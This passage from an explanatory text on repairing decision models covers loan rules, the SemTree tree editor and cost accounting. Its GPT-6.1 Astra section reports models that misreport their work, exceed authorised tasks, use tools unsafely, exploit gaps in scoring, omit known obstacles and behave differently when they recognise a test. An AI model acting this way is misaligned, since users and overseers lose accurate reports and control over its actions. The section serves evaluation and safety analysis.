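| 100 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 101 | grant | refuse | refuse |
| 110 (Bob) | refuse | grant | grant |
| 111 | grant | grant | grant |

This model passes every direction check that the original failed. Earning more, clearing debts or repaying an earlier loan never turns an approval into a rejection.

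A person still has to decide about customer 100. If Alice lent to 100, the check on income would fail again, because customer 000, who is identical except for having a high income, would still be refused. To satisfy the check, she would also have to lend to 000 and drop her second rule for people without debts. Refusing 100 is the simpler way to keep the policy consistent, but it isn't necessarily the better lending decision.

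The repaired model also refuses everyone who has never repaid a loan, so the bank can never take on a first-time borrower. None of the checks covers this, so an automatic loop would stop here and report success. Alice would see the problem as soon as someone showed her the new rule in words.

### SemTree's trained editor

*SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) automates more of the repair. The system makes decisions with a tree of questions in ordinary language, such as whether an advertisement claims that a product makes people taller. A separate model, called the judge, answers each question with "yes", "no" or "unknown". The system builds the tree from the judge's answers on past cases, choosing at each point the question that best separates the outcomes.

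Because each answer is recorded, a reviewer can find the question that caused an error. On BANKING77, a dataset of customer messages to sort by purpose, the first tree was right on 82.04% of 3,079 test messages. Choosing a better threshold for turning the judge's scores into answers raised accuracy to 84.83%. Reviewers then examined 122 suspicious answers, confirmed 83 as errors of the judge, and reworded 14 questions. After the judge learned from these corrections, accuracy reached 86.16%. About two thirds of the gain came from the threshold, which required no review of individual answers, so it makes sense to try such changes first.

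An editor based on a language model can also change the tree. It inspects errors, adds or rewrites questions, rebuilds branches, and undoes changes that made the results worse. Gao and colleagues trained it with a reward in which one additional point of F1, an accuracy measure that here gives each class equal weight, counts as much as five fewer questions per case. The reward also includes small penalties for each tool call and each invalid action.

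The editor was tested on ShARC, a task in which a system reads a written rule and a person's situation, then decides that the rule applies, that it doesn't, or that more information is needed.

| Decision method, same judge | Accuracy on 349 development cases | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge decides directly | 62.46% | 0.692 |
| Starting tree, which the untrained editor failed to improve | 64.47% | 0.686 |
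| Tree from the trained editor, first attempt | 73.35% | 0.714 |
| Tree from the trained editor, second attempt | 70.20% | 0.719 |

The comparison with the untrained editor shows that access to the tools was not enough. The gain in accuracy was 31 cases in the first attempt and 20 in the second. These are only two attempts, and Gao and colleagues give no result for the edited trees on ShARC's 8,276 test cases. F1 also rose less than accuracy, which suggests that the editor helped some classes much more than others.

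They did use the full test set for a simpler automatic repair, in which a language model reads the tree's errors and writes eight new questions. Accuracy rose from 64.39% to 67.70%. The repair corrected 975 wrong decisions but made 701 right ones wrong, which offset most of the improvement. The net gain of 274 is still too large to attribute to chance, since the difference would typically have been about 41 if each change had been equally likely to help or harm.

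Another repair shows why the bank needs to decide how serious each kind of error is. One rule bans advertising that a product increases height but exempts products for children's development. When the researchers made the exemption a separate question, false alarms fell from 24 to 5 on 65 listings, but missed violations rose from 0 to 3. The repair is worth making if a missed violation is less than about six times as serious as a false alarm.

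### Rejecting a whole model: GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can also reject a model before anyone uses it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its most advanced model. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking with the user. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also used external tools when doing so was unsafe.

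The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI found it hard to balance persistence with staying within limits. The company planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

The other actions would have been poor substitutes. A user can reject a single piece of work only if they know something is wrong with it, and this model's reports about its own work were unreliable. There was also no simple rule to add, because whether an action is within scope depends on what the user asked for.

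OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most capable models after a series of security incidents and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's own test results, in which the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra, the last released version, on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

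This is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-6.1 Astra's problem remained. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports an outside test of a different fault, in which models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. The startup Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra did this at a rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios, the lowest of the models tested.

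Unlike a loan classifier, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which makes such tests less reliable. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Models may also behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often consider what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests are probably more reliable for comparing two models than for predicting how often either will misbehave. A developer needs such a comparison to decide whether a new model is worse than the one it would replace.

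### Scoring a whole cycle

Accuracy alone can't show whether a round of queries and repairs was worthwhile. A bank needs at least four numbers: the errors removed, the errors added, the cases rejected, and the human time spent. With c as the cost of an error, r the cost of a review and h the cost of an hour of other work, the gain is

c · (removed − added) − r · rejected − h · hours.

The table applies this to three ways of handling the flaw that causes 100 errors a month, with c = 100, r = 20 and h = 60.

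| Approach | Errors removed | Errors added | Cases rejected | Hours of other work | Gain in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful correction | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 3,600 |
| Quick correction | 90 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 5,400 |
| Reject every affected case | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 6,000 |

From the second month, when the corrections need no further work, all three gain 6,000 a month. The quick correction then gains as much as the careful one, but each month it gives 30 customers wrong decisions that the old model would have got right. If some of these customers belong to a legally protected group, the average cost of an error is the wrong figure to use for their cases.

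Rejection is a useful baseline for any automated repairer, since a bank can introduce it immediately. An evaluation should also count all the human work that a method needs, including labels and verdicts that researchers obtained from another model instead of a person. It should report how many cases the system rejects, because a system that rejects everything makes no errors.

The cases used for scoring should be different from those that guided the repair. In one recorded session, SemTree's editor raised accuracy on 128 cases from 67.97% to 70.31%, or three more correct predictions. It used those same cases to decide which edits to keep, so some of the gain may be luck. The problem grows when a bank repeats the cycle, because each round that uses the test cases makes them less independent of the model.

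New applications can supply fresh test cases, but not for people the bank refuses. After the second round, the bank refuses everyone who has never repaid a loan. To find out whether those refusals are errors, it could lend to a small random sample of these people and count any defaults as a cost of the cycle.
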